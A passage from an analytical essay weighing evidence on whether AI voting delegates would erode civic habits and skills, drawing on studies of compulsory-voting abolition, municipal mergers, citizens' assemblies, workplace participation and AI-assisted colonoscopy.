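The average for the American states is the best single guess for individual habit. It draws on far more people and elections than the New Haven estimate, and it leaves out most of the influence of neighbours, which the rain estimate includes. By that estimate, nearly all of the loss is the 20 points that residents gave up when they accepted the delegates, and habit adds only a little more.

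The formula assumes that people who stop voting lose the habit as readily as the people in these studies gained it. The studies mostly concern people on the edge of voting, whom a letter or a birthday could tip into taking part. Delegates would also attract people who have voted for thirty years, and their habit may be sturdier. (Countries that have abolished compulsory voting come closer to testing what happens when established voters are free to stop.)

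It also assumes that somewhat different people stay away each time. If the same fifth of residents use their delegates every spring, they have already stopped voting, so losing the habit cannot lower turnout further. Turnout then stays 20 points lower, and the lost habit matters only if the city withdraws the delegates and wants these residents to vote again.

Assuming that each missed vote directly affects only the next election, so that its influence soon dies away, may understate the fall in turnout. In the birthday studies, the effect of a first vote barely shrank over twenty years. Coppock and Green's *Supplementary Information to Is Voting Habit Forming?* (2015) explains that this is a total effect, which includes the influence of any votes in between. If every missed vote lowered turnout by a tenth as much at all later elections, a lasting fall of 20 points would reach 22 at the second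 election, 24 at the third and 38 at the tenth. The fall would take nine more years to nearly double, and this calculation treats residents of all ages as if they formed habits like 18-year-olds.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the influence neighbours have on each other. A letter or a birthday affects scattered individuals, but a city that offers everyone a delegate affects whole streets, as rain does. Even if the rain estimates are too high, some of the effect they measure would probably occur in the imaginary city. A resident who still wanted to vote would hear fewer arguments about the playground and meet fewer people on the way to the school hall.

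## What happens when participation is withdrawn?

Regular voters have not yet handed their ballots to AI delegates in any city. But some governments have stopped requiring people to vote, and others have moved decisions further from the people they affect. Researchers can check how fast participation fell after such changes, whether knowledge and confidence fell with it, and whether any of these recovered.

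### Twenty years of fines in Vaud

In 1924 the Swiss canton of Vaud made voting in federal referendums compulsory for men aged 20 to 65. Swiss women could not yet vote. Supporters hoped the law would "foster civic virtue in all classes of society". A man who did not vote and had no valid excuse owed two francs, a little more than an ordinary worker's hourly wage, and the local police collected it at his door. The canton suspended the law during the Second World War, restored it in late 1945 and abolished it in 1948, mainly because it was expensive to administer.

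If voting had become a habit, turnout should have stayed high after the fines stopped. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2018), in *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation*, tested this by comparing Vaud with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of cantons without compulsory voting. They chose the weights so that its turnout matched Vaud's from 1900 to 1924. Any later gap is then probably due to the law.

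The law raised turnout by about 30 percentage points on average, but this increase disappeared after 1948. By 1940, about 45,000 of the canton's 101,000 voters had reached voting age under the law. Bechtel and colleagues calculated that if only half of them had acquired a lasting habit of voting, turnout should have stayed about 22 points higher.

The law applied only to federal referendums, so its effects also show whether people who must vote on one thing start taking part in others. Turnout in Vaud's own cantonal referendums rose by 53 points when they fell on the same day as a federal one, but by only 13 points on other days. Most of the increase therefore came from men who were at the polling station anyway. These gains also disappeared when the canton abolished the law. Although turnout in federal referendums nearly doubled, Vaud's share of all signatures on Swiss petitions to put federal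 questions on the ballot fell from 12.7% before the law to 4.9% under it. The share in the artificial Vaud barely changed.

The Vaud data rule out a strong voting habit more clearly than a weak one. In the American birthday studies, an average of about 10% of any extra turnout carried over to the next vote, and at that rate an extra 30 points would leave only 3. A second analysis of the Swiss data put the lasting effect at −1 point, give or take about 4, so 3 points is just possible. The New Haven estimate implies 14 points and the rain estimates imply at least 18, which are both too large to fit the Swiss data. The result also counts against the gloomier calculation in which the effects of many votes add up, because these men had voted under the law for years.

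### Both sides of an Alpine border

The Austrian state of Carinthia required citizens to vote in national elections from 1986 to 1992, while the neighbouring state of Salzburg never did. *Compulsory Voting and Political Participation* (Gaebler, Potrafke and Roesel, 2019) compared 24 Carinthian municipalities with 41 in Salzburg, all within 30 kilometres of the border. The requirement raised turnout by about 3.4 percentage points. A much larger increase was unlikely, because turnout in the area was already around 88% and the authorities seldom enforced the fines.

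After 1992, the difference between the two sides returned to its pre-1986 level, and it was still at that level in 2017. But a rise of 3.4 points is too small to reveal much about habit, because the margin of error is wide enough that a third of the rise could have persisted undetected. Gaebler and colleagues also cite earlier Austrian research on longer polling hours, which raised turnout while they lasted but had no effect on later elections without them.

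Gaebler and colleagues also used surveys from 1990, 1999 and 2008 to compare the four Austrian states that had compulsory voting in 1990 with the five that did not. More surprisingly, compulsory voting, while in force, seems to have made people less likely to discuss politics with friends or belong to a party. There was no clear difference in political interest or in participation in petitions and demonstrations. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that an outside obligation weakens people's own reasons for taking part. The evidence for this is thin, since only the 1990 survey took place before abolition and anything else that changed in those four states during the 1990s would distort the comparison.

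### The Netherlands after 1970

Dutch voters had to turn up at the polling station from 1917 until 1970. They could refuse the ballot paper, but very few did, according to *The Problem of Low and Unequal Voter Turnout* (Lijphart, 1998). *Compulsory Voting and Voter Turnout in the Low Countries* (Hennau and Ackaert, 2022) reports that the share of people who stayed away tripled at the first national and local elections after the obligation ended.

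Turnout fell more among less educated voters. In the 1967 parliamentary election, it was 93% among the least educated and about 97% among the most educated. In the first election without the obligation, Lijphart writes, it was about 70% in the two least educated of five groups and 87% in the most educated.

Over the next fifty years, turnout recovered in general elections but not in local ones. General election turnout fell to 73% in 1998, then rose to 79% in 2002 and 80% in 2003, according to Statistics Netherlands' *More political awareness in 2002*. In 2021 it was 79%. Local turnout kept falling, and by 2022 half of the electorate did not vote. Leiden University's *Why is there no longer compulsory voting in the Netherlands?* (2023) attributes a fall of 10 to 20% in provincial and municipal turnout to abolition.

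The Dutch case has no comparison region like Salzburg, so nobody can say how much of the later decline would have happened anyway. Turnout has tended to fall across the world's democracies since about 1970. *Is compulsory voting a solution to low and declining turnout?* (Kostelka, Singh and Blais, 2024) finds that compulsory voting reduces this decline only where governments enforce it. Still, Dutch general elections offer some evidence against the fear of endless decline, because most people were still voting two generations after the obligation ended, despite the initial drop in turnout.

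### Flanders in 2024

Belgium made voting compulsory in 1893. In 2021, the region of Flanders abolished the requirement for local elections, starting in October 2024, while Wallonia and Brussels kept it. Between the 2018 and 2024 local elections, turnout fell from about 92% to 63% in Flanders and from 87% to 84% in the rest of the country. Hooghe and Stiers (2025), in *Abolishing Compulsory Voting*, put the Flemish fall at almost 26 points, which is roughly the 29-point drop minus the decline elsewhere.

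Women and people with little interest in politics were more likely to stop voting, as they had been in the Netherlands. The evidence on education conflicts. Hooghe and Stiers found no significant effect, but an evaluation discussed in the Flemish Parliament found that less educated and younger people tended not to vote, according to The Brussels Times' *Without mandatory voting, young, less educated voters tend to stay away*. Both findings could be right, because less educated people are often less interested in politics, and a study that compares people with the same level of interest may find no separate effect of education. The evaluation also found that most non-voters gave practical reasons, such as illness or a holiday, and that government campaigns to encourage voting had limited success.

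Flanders matters most to the erosion argument because researchers there measured more than turnout. Dieter Stiers and Shane Singh surveyed Belgians four times in 2024: before and after the June national elections, when everyone had to vote, and before and after the October local elections. They asked about interest in politics, trust in institutions, satisfaction with democracy, and internal and external efficacy, and tested knowledge with four factual questions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Forcing people to vote doesn’t make them more engaged citizens, study finds* that none of these changed differently in Flanders than in the rest of Belgium. Even people who said they had stopped voting showed no measurable loss of interest in politics or support for democracy.

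This is direct evidence that turnout can collapse while knowledge and confidence hold up, at least for a few weeks. Stiers calls the short period the most important caveat, because such attitudes seldom change quickly. The Flemish respondents had all been obliged to vote only four months earlier, which may have kept their interest up. Four factual questions are also a weak test of whether somebody could draft an objection or find the right official. Mill feared that people under a good despot would gradually stop informing themselves, and that loss would take years to appear.

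### Did the habit fade, or was there none?

Turnout fell as soon as each of these governments stopped requiring people to vote. One explanation is that voting habits decay almost immediately, even after decades of practice. The other is that people who vote to avoid a fine never form a habit that could decay.

Belgian surveys from before 2024 help to distinguish people who lost the habit of voting from those who never wanted to vote. In a 2010 survey, about 32% of respondents said they would not vote in local elections if they didn't have to, according to Hennau and Ackaert. In another, from 2015, 23% were certain they would never vote again, and only 57% said they would always vote. The share of Flemings who stayed at home in 2024, 37%, was close to what people had predicted years earlier. Most of them probably did not lose a habit that autumn, because they had never wanted to vote. The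 fall in petition signatures in Vaud suggests the same.

In a 2012 Swiss survey, 88% of non-voters thought that public involvement in politics is important. For this reason, Bechtel and colleagues doubt their own comparison between compulsory voting and taking off one's shoes at airport security, which few people would keep doing if the rule ended.

If habits decay immediately, one spring of AI delegates could undo ten years of participatory budgeting in the imaginary city. The second explanation, that compulsion creates no habit, fits the evidence better. This gives less reason to fear rapid decay, but it also makes compulsory voting a weaker guide to delegation than it first appears, because the city's residents came to the school hall by choice and have habits to lose.

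Unlike delegation, abolition also gives parties a reason to bring absent voters back, because a Fleming who stays at home has no influence on the result. When a delegate votes for a resident, she is still counted in the total, so the city's records would show full participation and officials might not notice that anything was missing.

### When the town hall moves further away

In 2007 Denmark merged many of its municipalities, reducing the total from 271 to 98. Residents of the merged municipalities could still vote for a council, but it now served far more people and often sat in another town. Other municipalities kept their old borders, which gave researchers a comparison group. The national government imposed the reform, so it is less likely that the merged municipalities were simply those where people had already lost interest.

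Lassen and Serritzlew (2011), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, used surveys from before and after the reform to compare how the two groups changed in internal efficacy, which is people's belief that they can understand local politics and take part in it. They found that a larger municipality had a "sizeable detrimental effect" on this belief. One reason to expect this, which Lassen gives in *Size and Equal Opportunity in the Democratic Process*, is that people in large municipalities are more distant from their politicians and so may doubt that they can influence them. Distance may also hurt some social groups more than others.

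The Danish case is in one respect a better parallel to delegation than compulsory voting is, because Danes had taken part in local politics voluntarily and then became more distant from the decisions. An AI delegate might have a similar effect on a resident who used to know which councillor had backed the playground and now receives the result by email. However, the Danish studies measured confidence rather than ability. A woman who no longer feels that she understands her council may be as capable as before but have a more complicated council to understand.

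The loss also seems to have been temporary. Kjær and Houlberg conclude in *Democratic recovery after municipal reforms* that the negative effects of the mergers do not last. Denmark kept the merged municipalities, so their size cannot fully explain the early fall in confidence. The upheaval may have mattered more, and residents may have needed a few years to learn who was in charge of what. Confidence recovered although no power had returned, which is reassuring about people's ability to adapt, but people can also adapt by expecting less.

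Voters in Finland adapted more actively. The economists Tuukka Saarimaa and Janne Tukiainen found that after municipal mergers there, people concentrated their votes on candidates from their old municipality to make sure it had somebody on the new council. They had lost their own local government but could still act together. An AI delegate that predicted each resident's preferences separately might never produce this tactic, which only works if neighbours agree on it.

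### Flint without its council's powers

Some American states go further and temporarily replace elected local government. In late 2011 Michigan put the nearly bankrupt city of Flint under an emergency manager, who took over the powers of the mayor and council. In April 2014, still under emergency management, the city began drawing its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. The water corroded old pipes and carried lead into people's homes.

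Residents complained within weeks about the water's colour and smell. In March 2015 the council voted 7 to 1 to go back to Detroit's water supply, but the manager refused. Residents collected samples from their taps for researchers at Virginia Tech, and a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, showed that more children now had high levels of lead in their blood. The city returned to Detroit's water that October.

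After more than three years without effective local democracy, people in Flint could still notice a fault, gather evidence and organise, but the officials who could have fixed the problem did not have to listen to them. One city in an emergency can't show what happens on average, and brown water is much easier to notice than a biased ranking of storm drains. Still, Flint shows that correction can be slow even when citizens have kept their skills.

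### Decline that nobody ordered

Participation has also fallen where no government withdrew the opportunity to participate. Kostelka and Blais studied national elections since 1945 in *The Generational and Institutional Sources of the Global Decline in Voter Turnout* (2021), and concluded that the most plausible causes were generational change and a growing number of elections. Newer generations vote less than older ones did, so turnout falls as they replace them, even if nobody loses the habit of voting. The eighteen-year-olds of the imaginary city could cause the same kind of decline if they never started casting their own votes, and it would take decades to show fully in the turnout figures.

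The second cause supports the case for delegates. Voting takes time, and people vote less when they are asked to vote often. Lijphart uses this to explain the low turnout in Switzerland, which has six or seven voting days a year, and in the United States, which has two or three. If a city asked its residents to decide on every playground and bus shelter, they would probably tire of voting, whether or not the city used AI.

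Civic organisations also declined. Robert Putnam reported in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that Americans' attendance at club meetings had fallen by 58% in about 25 years. He guessed that generational change explained about half of the wider decline in civic life and television about a quarter, with long working hours and suburban sprawl explaining less. On this account, people stopped taking part because they had other things to do, and their children never learned to take part.

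Theda Skocpol disagreed about where the change began. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), she described the large federations that many Americans had once belonged to, such as fraternal orders and veterans' associations. A shop assistant could join a local lodge, run its meetings and rise to state or national office. From the 1960s, educated and wealthy people moved to advocacy groups with professional staff in Washington. These groups raised money by post and from foundations, so they needed donors and experts but had little need for local chapters. Ordinary members stopped taking part less because they chose to leave than because they no longer had organizations to belong to.

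Both processes probably contributed, but they have different implications for AI. If Putnam is right, AI delegates are one more convenience that keeps people at home, and a city could respond by making its meetings more attractive. If Skocpol is right, the danger is that organisers will stop recruiting people. A campaign for a bus line now has to find supporters, persuade them and get them to the school hall. Once delegates cast the votes, the campaign may do better to hire someone who knows how delegates respond to a proposal, leaving its volunteers with nothing to do. Making meetings more attractive would not help then, because nobody would be inviting people to them.

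### What came back

Participation can return quickly if a government forces it. When Vaud restored its fines in 1945, turnout jumped again. A city that withdrew its delegates would probably not fine anyone, so it would depend on residents returning voluntarily.

American poll taxes suggest that participation could take a long time to recover. Several states used to charge people to vote, which lowered turnout sharply. Bechtel and colleagues cite research by John Lott and Lawrence Kenny showing that turnout took up to 30 years to recover, and suggest that people may respond faster to a change in the cost of not voting than to a fall in the cost of voting. But many of the same states also used literacy tests and violence to keep Black citizens from voting, so the tax may not be the main reason for the slow recovery. The comparison is also limited because AI delegates wouldn't stop anyone from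 taking part in person.

| Case | What changed | What fell | How fast | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaud, 1948 | No more fines for missing federal referendums | Turnout, by about 30 points | Almost at once | No |
| Carinthia, 1992 | Voting in national elections became voluntary | Turnout, by about 3.4 points | By the next election | No |
| Netherlands, 1970 | Voting became voluntary | Turnout, as non-voting tripled | At the first elections | Not to the old level; steady in general elections, still falling in local ones |
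| Flanders, 2024 | Voting in local elections became voluntary | Turnout, by 26 to 29 points, but not knowledge, interest or efficacy | At the first election | Too early to say |
| Denmark, 2007 | Many municipalities merged | Internal efficacy | Within a few years | Yes, without a return to small municipalities |
| US poll taxes | Voting cost money | Turnout | Soon after the tax began | Yes, but it took up to 30 years |
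| Democracies since about 1970 | New generations, more elections | Turnout | Over decades | Not in general |
| US associations | Members stayed at home, or organisers stopped needing them | Attendance at club meetings, by 58% | Over about 25 years | Not by 2000 |

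## Does taking part build civic skills?

After Flanders made local voting voluntary, turnout fell sharply, but knowledge and confidence did not, at least within a few weeks. Perhaps voting had never taught people much, since marking a ballot takes only a few minutes. Mill and Pateman hoped people would learn from harder work, such as sitting on a jury or helping to run a factory.

People who take part in collective decisions are usually good at politics, but that may be because people with political skills are more likely to take part. Researchers who rule this out still need to test what people can do, and they seldom have. Most have asked people how interested or confident they feel, or checked whether they voted later.

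### Skills learned at church suppers

The standard account of civic skills comes from the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady in *Voice and Equality* (1995). They argue that political activity takes time, money and skill, and that adults pick up much of the skill in places that have little to do with politics. A woman who organises her church's annual supper has to call a meeting, divide up the work and write to suppliers. If the council later proposes to close her street, she already has many of the skills a campaign requires.

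Verba and his colleagues interviewed about 2,500 Americans at length in 1990. They asked whether, at work, at church or in an association, people had recently written a letter, helped make decisions at a meeting, planned or led a meeting, or given a speech. People who had done more of these things were more active in politics, even compared with others of similar education and income.

Jobs offered the most practice in civic skills, but mainly to educated people in good positions, who tended to have other advantages too. Churches spread this practice more evenly. Protestant congregations, which leave more of their business to ordinary members, gave people more practice than Catholic parishes did.

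The survey measured practice rather than skill, since nobody checked whether the letters were any good. It also can't show whether the practice or the skill came first. A congregation is likely to ask its most confident speaker to give a speech, and she might have spoken up at a council meeting even if she had never joined a church. Comparing people with the same education doesn't solve this problem, because they can still differ greatly in how much they enjoy running things.

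### What a ballot teaches

Researchers have much better evidence on voting, from the same birthday comparisons they use to study voting habits. In *Does voting have upstream and downstream consequences?*, Holbein and Rangel (2020) made these comparisons using large surveys from two countries, covering both voluntary and compulsory voting.

Being old enough made young people much more likely to vote. It had no detectable effect on their political interest, memberships, social awareness or political knowledge, either in the run-up to the election or in the months and years after it. Holbein and Rangel's estimates were also precise. A small or noisy study can find no effect because it would have missed one, but a precise estimate close to zero rules out all but small effects. (The limit is somewhat looser for people who actually voted, since the averages include eligible people who stayed at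 home.)

*Is Voting Transformative?* (Holbein, Rangel and colleagues, 2023) reports another birthday comparison, using two waves of a large survey of young Americans. It then combines the results with those of every earlier study that could separate the effects of voting from existing differences between voters and non-voters. People induced to vote, by whatever means, were afterwards "(precisely) no different" in their wider attitudes and behaviour from similar people who had not been induced to vote.

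This is strong evidence against the idea that voting by itself makes people more knowledgeable or engaged, but weaker evidence about whether elections do. Two classmates born a week apart see the same posters, hear the same arguments at dinner and sit through the same lessons on how parliament works. If elections teach people in these ways, both classmates learn, so comparing them won't reveal the effect. In the imaginary city, a single resident who hands her ballot to an AI delegate still lives among people arguing about the playground, but those arguments may stop if everyone delegates.

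### Studying for the vote

If Mill was right that people under a good despot have little reason to inform themselves about public affairs, having the right to vote should make people look for information, at least for a few weeks.

Leininger, Schäfer and colleagues, in *Coming of voting age*, tested this on German adolescents, again by comparing those with birthdays on either side of the voting-age cutoff. Those who could vote were more likely to discuss politics with family and friends and to use a voting advice application, but their basic political interest was no different. So being able to vote seems to give people a reason to look things up without making them more political in general.

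Experiments that tie payment to voting give mixed results on whether voting makes people better informed. During Quebec's 2007 provincial election, Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks paid students to complete surveys, but told a randomly chosen group that they would get the money only if they also voted. *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?* (2008) reports that those students learned little or nothing from having to vote. In San Francisco's 2011 city election, Victoria Shineman offered some people a payment for voting, and *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (2018) reports that they knew more about the election afterwards.

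Both experiments were small, so chance may explain the difference. The ballots may also have mattered, because San Franciscans had to rank candidates for mayor and decide on a list of local measures, which is hard to do without reading something, while a student in Quebec could pick a familiar party. If the type of ballot does matter, people should study more for a participatory budget with 33 projects than for a vote between parties, and residents who delegate the budget would miss out on more learning.

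Tools that advise voters without replacing them do not seem to reduce voters' knowledge. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. Users had 87% higher odds of reporting that they voted than non-users. The link with knowledge of the issues was weak. The partial correlation was 0.09, with a margin of error that just includes zero, so using the tool accounted for about 0.8% of the variation in knowledge that other factors left unexplained. Results also varied widely between studies, and people who seek out such a tool are probably more interested in politics to begin with.

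### Schools or pools of democracy?

Members of associations such as choirs and parents' groups are more politically active than other people. One explanation, which political scientists call "schools of democracy", is that associations train their members, as Tocqueville thought. The alternative is that associations are "pools of democracy", which attract people who are already engaged.

Researchers can test the two explanations with LISS, a Dutch survey panel in which the same people answer the same questions every year. In three successive surveys about associations, about 29% of the panel never reported taking an active part in one and 26% always did. The test relies on people whose participation changed. About 8% joined an association after the first survey and stayed, and others were active at first and then left.

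Before they joined, the people who took part already discussed politics with about 2.5 people on average, compared with 2.0 among those who stayed out. They were also more interested in politics, more confident that they could influence it, and more experienced in activities such as contacting officials or attending demonstrations. Much of the gap came from differences in education and personality.

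People changed little after they joined. They gained 0.08 more political discussion partners per year than people who did not join, perhaps only because they had met more people. They did not discuss politics more often, and their interest, confidence and political activity did not grow any faster. Following them for an average of 2.5 years instead of 1.5 made no difference.

The people who left are even more relevant to the erosion argument, because they stopped practising. They were already less engaged than those who stayed, but after leaving they declined no faster on any of the measures. If associations had been sustaining their members' political engagement, leaving should have led to a faster decline on at least one measure within a year or two.

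The panel's main limit is its broad definition of participation, which covers everything from sports clubs to trade unions. Someone who plays football on Saturdays can count as a participant without learning anything about running a meeting. Too few people joined or left activist groups to test those separately. The survey also measured interest, confidence and behaviour rather than skills, so it could not have distinguished a new treasurer who had learned to read a budget from one who hadn't. Respondents were 16 or older, and many had probably learned what associations could teach them long before the first survey.

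### Jurors and budget voters

A jury has to reach a decision together, and courts summon people whether or not they care about public life. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), the communication scholar John Gastil and colleagues matched court records with voting records in eight American counties. They compared jurors who deliberated with jurors whose service ended before deliberation, for example because the defendant pleaded guilty. Whether a jury gets to deliberate has little to do with how public-spirited its members are.

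Gastil and colleagues found that people who had seldom voted became a few percentage points more likely to vote after deliberating in a criminal case. Regular voters changed little because they had little room to improve. Civil cases showed no such effect, although Tocqueville had expected civil juries to teach more. A criminal verdict may feel more important. The study measured turnout, so jurors may have become more willing to vote without getting better at weighing evidence.

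Participatory budgeting seems to have a similar effect. In *Testing the Participation Hypothesis*, Carolina Johnson, Jacob Carlson and Sonya Reynolds matched people who had taken part in New York City's participatory budget with similar people in the voter files. Taking part raised the probability of voting in later elections by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and by more among young people and others who tend to vote less.

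The New York estimate is less certain than the jury estimate. Voter files record a person's age, address and past turnout, but not whether she had recently become angry about the state of her local park. Someone who votes on park repairs for that reason might have voted for mayor that year anyway. Voting in one American election raises the chance of voting in another by 10 points. The New York estimate is close to that, which suggests that budget voting may build the same sort of habit, though both figures measure turnout rather than skill.

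### Fifty people and 25 million euros

Members of citizens' assemblies have to do much more, spending days hearing experts and arguing. These assemblies are one kind of *minipublic*, a discussion forum whose members roughly resemble the population.

Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs combined 100 quantitative studies from 1980 to 2020 on how various forms of citizen participation affect participants. Minipublics increased knowledge, internal efficacy and reasoning skills. "Participatory processes", which include participatory budgeting, seemed to increase knowledge but not internal efficacy. Referendums and citizens' initiatives seemed to increase both. Theuwis and colleagues treat the findings on participatory processes, referendums and initiatives as preliminary because there are few studies.

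The referendum result conflicts with the birthday studies, in which people learned nothing from voting. Perhaps people learn more from deciding an issue than from choosing a party. But the referendum evidence is weaker. It comes from a handful of studies, and people who vote in referendums choose to do so, so they may have differed from non-voters to begin with. The birthday studies have large samples and compare people whose eligibility to vote depended on when they were born.

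How long the gains from minipublics last is unclear. Many researchers survey members just before and just after the event, but anyone who has just spent a weekend on a topic will know more about it. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies of effects that outlast the event or reach people who weren't there. They found some consistent signs of such effects, but consider the evidence for most of them tentative.

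*Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, a review of nearly 70 studies by People Powered, which promotes such processes, concludes more confidently that assemblies reliably increase members' knowledge, skills and political efficacy. Recent experiments support the conclusion on knowledge but disagree on efficacy.

The most useful study concerns a 2024 assembly in which 50 residents decided how to distribute €25 million from the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn. They met for six weekends, heard from scholars and campaigners, and knew that a legally binding trust would carry out their decision. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared members with volunteers whom the selection algorithm had not picked. They surveyed both groups before the first meeting, straight after the last one and eight months later.

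Members learned a good deal about how wealth is distributed in Austria, and their views converged on particular taxes. Their political efficacy and wider civic engagement did not measurably change. The volunteers as a whole were already more politically engaged than the general population, even though the algorithm had made the assembly resemble Austria in traits such as age and education. A simple comparison between members and ordinary Austrians would therefore have credited the assembly with engagement that members already had.

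With only 50 members, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in efficacy. But no other experiment has been more like the imaginary city's budget. This one involved more money and far more discussion than the city's, yet its members did not become noticeably more confident.

The city of Lisbon runs a citizens' assembly whose members it chooses by lot. According to *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies*, two full days of discussion increased members' knowledge of the issue and their belief that government responds to citizens (external efficacy), but not their confidence in their own ability to understand and take part in politics (internal efficacy). Members also did not get better at recognising what makes collective decisions difficult.

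In Finland, Värttö, Jäske and colleagues, in *Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues*, also found a rise in external efficacy, while internal efficacy rose only when they asked about local democracy. At town hall meetings in one German city, external efficacy rose among residents who took an active part but not among people who only listened. (The active residents had come by random invitation and the listeners on their own initiative, so the two groups may have differed from the start.)

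The strongest contrary result also comes from Germany. *The Impact of Citizens’ Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* compares 435 people who attended assemblies with their members of parliament to 2,748 other constituents, and reports substantial gains in trust, efficacy and political participation. Disslbacher and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their own assembly was private and had no link to public institutions. External efficacy moves more easily than internal efficacy, perhaps because talking to a politician who listens gives people more reason to think that politicians listen than to think that they themselves understand politics better.

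If so, part of the effect of assemblies is to change people's opinion of the government. Greater trust in a council is worth having, but it doesn't by itself make residents better at catching the council's mistakes.

### Twenty minutes a week

Pateman claimed that having a say at work prepares people for politics. For a long time, the evidence came from surveys, and confident workers may have chosen employers who would listen to them. Wu and Paluck (2020) tested the claim with an experiment in a Chinese textile factory, reported in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*.

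The factory's 65 sewing groups, with 1,752 workers, started each day with a 20-minute meeting at which a supervisor lectured them and set each worker's production target. Wu and Paluck randomly chose some groups to run the meeting differently once a week for six weeks. In those meetings, the workers discussed their problems and announced their own targets while the supervisor kept quiet. The other groups held their usual meeting while a research assistant sat in and took notes.

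Four weeks after the last meeting, workers who had done the talking were less deferential than those in the other groups. They agreed less with statements such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn" (an average of 3.87 on a six-point scale, against 4.23). They were also less likely to believe that people get what they deserve, and reported more interest in politics (4.06 against 3.80). Wu and Paluck describe the changes in attitude as roughly one standard deviation, which would normally count as large, though the raw differences are about a third of a point or less. A second experiment, with 172 administrative staff at an American university, found similar changes in attitude two weeks after the meetings ended.

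Both kinds of meeting covered the same matters, so the participants who spoke did not learn more about sewing than the others. They also gained little power beyond naming their own targets. Speaking while someone in charge listened was apparently enough to produce the effect. An AI delegate that speaks for a resident would take that experience away from her, even if it said what she would have said.

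Less deference could help people contest an AI system, because they have to doubt an official answer before they will look into it. But the Chinese workers also came to think better of their factory's management, although it had given them little. A council that held friendly meetings about its AI delegates could win the same goodwill without making the delegates more accurate.

The outcomes were all self-reported, and the research assistants who had run the meetings also handed out the survey. Workers they had spent six weeks encouraging to speak up may have guessed which answers would please them. Wu and Paluck want future studies to observe behaviour.

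### What delegation would take away

| Activity | Clearest change | How researchers measured it | When they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting once | None, apart from later turnout in some countries | Surveys and voting records | Months to decades later |
| Joining an association | Slightly more people to discuss politics with | Self-reports | Over 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Deliberating on a criminal jury | Infrequent voters vote a little more | Voting records | Later elections |
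| Taking part in New York's participatory budget | 8.4 points more likely to vote | Voting records | Later elections |
| Distributing €25 million in Austria | More factual knowledge | Survey questions about wealth | Straight afterwards and after eight months |
| Speaking at work meetings | Less deference, more reported interest in politics | Self-reports | Two to four weeks later |

It is fairly well established that casting a ballot teaches people little. Deciding with others plausibly teaches them more, but the evidence is weaker because the studies are smaller and mostly follow people for a shorter time. Assemblies also differ from elections in several ways at once. For example, members hear from experts for days, so they might have learned as much from a good course of lectures without deciding anything.

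Nobody in the studies behind this table had to draft an objection, find the error in a set of accounts or persuade a reluctant neighbour to sign something. The closest measure is "reasoning skills" in the meta-analysis by Theuwis and colleagues. The erosion argument depends on people's ability to do these things. Researchers could test this fairly easily, for instance by giving former assembly members and unsuccessful volunteers the same flawed council report and counting the flaws each group finds.

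On present evidence, residents would lose little skill by letting an AI delegate fill in their ballots, provided that they keep drafting proposals and arguing about them. They may well not, because people argue in the school hall when they are about to vote, and they have less reason to persuade one another once delegates hold the votes. Delegates that also speak for their owners, like the agents that Anthis and colleagues tested, replace the discussion directly, so people would lose more practice with them than with the voting agents in Aarau.

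AI takes away less practice in civic skills when it doesn't make the decision itself. When it only gives advice, residents still decide, and voting advice applications may even teach them a little. A mediator such as the Habermas Machine keeps residents involved, but they never have to answer one another face to face or find wording that both sides can accept. Software that sorts comments for officials doesn't reduce their practice at all.

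If Verba and his colleagues are right about where people learn civic skills, the most important delegation to AI may happen at work. Far more people write letters and run meetings there than in public life. An office that leaves both tasks to AI could deprive its staff of practice they would have used years later to oppose a road scheme. This could happen without any city council deciding to delegate anything.

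Few people take part in the demanding activities. Michels (2011), in *Innovations in Democratic Governance*, points out that citizen participation benefits only those who take part, who are often few. Most residents of the imaginary city never drafted a proposal, so delegation cannot erode their skill at drafting one. The loss would fall on the few who did and on those who would have taken over from them. Suppose sixty residents draft the proposals each spring, and ten of them move away or retire every year. Even if none of the sixty forgets how to draft, the city will have nobody who can do the work after six years if delegates keep newcomers from learning it.

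## Does relying on AI weaken skills and the will to take part?

The studies of civic skills followed people who took part themselves, so they can't show whether relying on AI would stop newcomers from learning. Researchers in other fields have tested reliance directly by letting people work with an AI system, taking it away, and measuring how well they perform without it. Most of these experiments concern medicine, school or programming.

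A resident who has used an AI delegate for four years might fail to challenge a bad budget because she has forgotten how, never learned how, or knows how but doesn't try. Each case needs a different remedy. A refresher course helps only people who once had the skill, and no course helps someone who has the skill but sees no point in using it.

### Doctors who already had the skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such software routinely, and looked only at examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4%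 in the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. It also notes that this one was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season may explain part of the decline.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and in 27.2% after they stopped. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows a fall of about 5 percentage points, which is close to the Polish result.

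Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Earlier research had found that doctors move their eyes around the screen less when the software is on. If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors had picked up a temporary careless habit rather than lost their skill.

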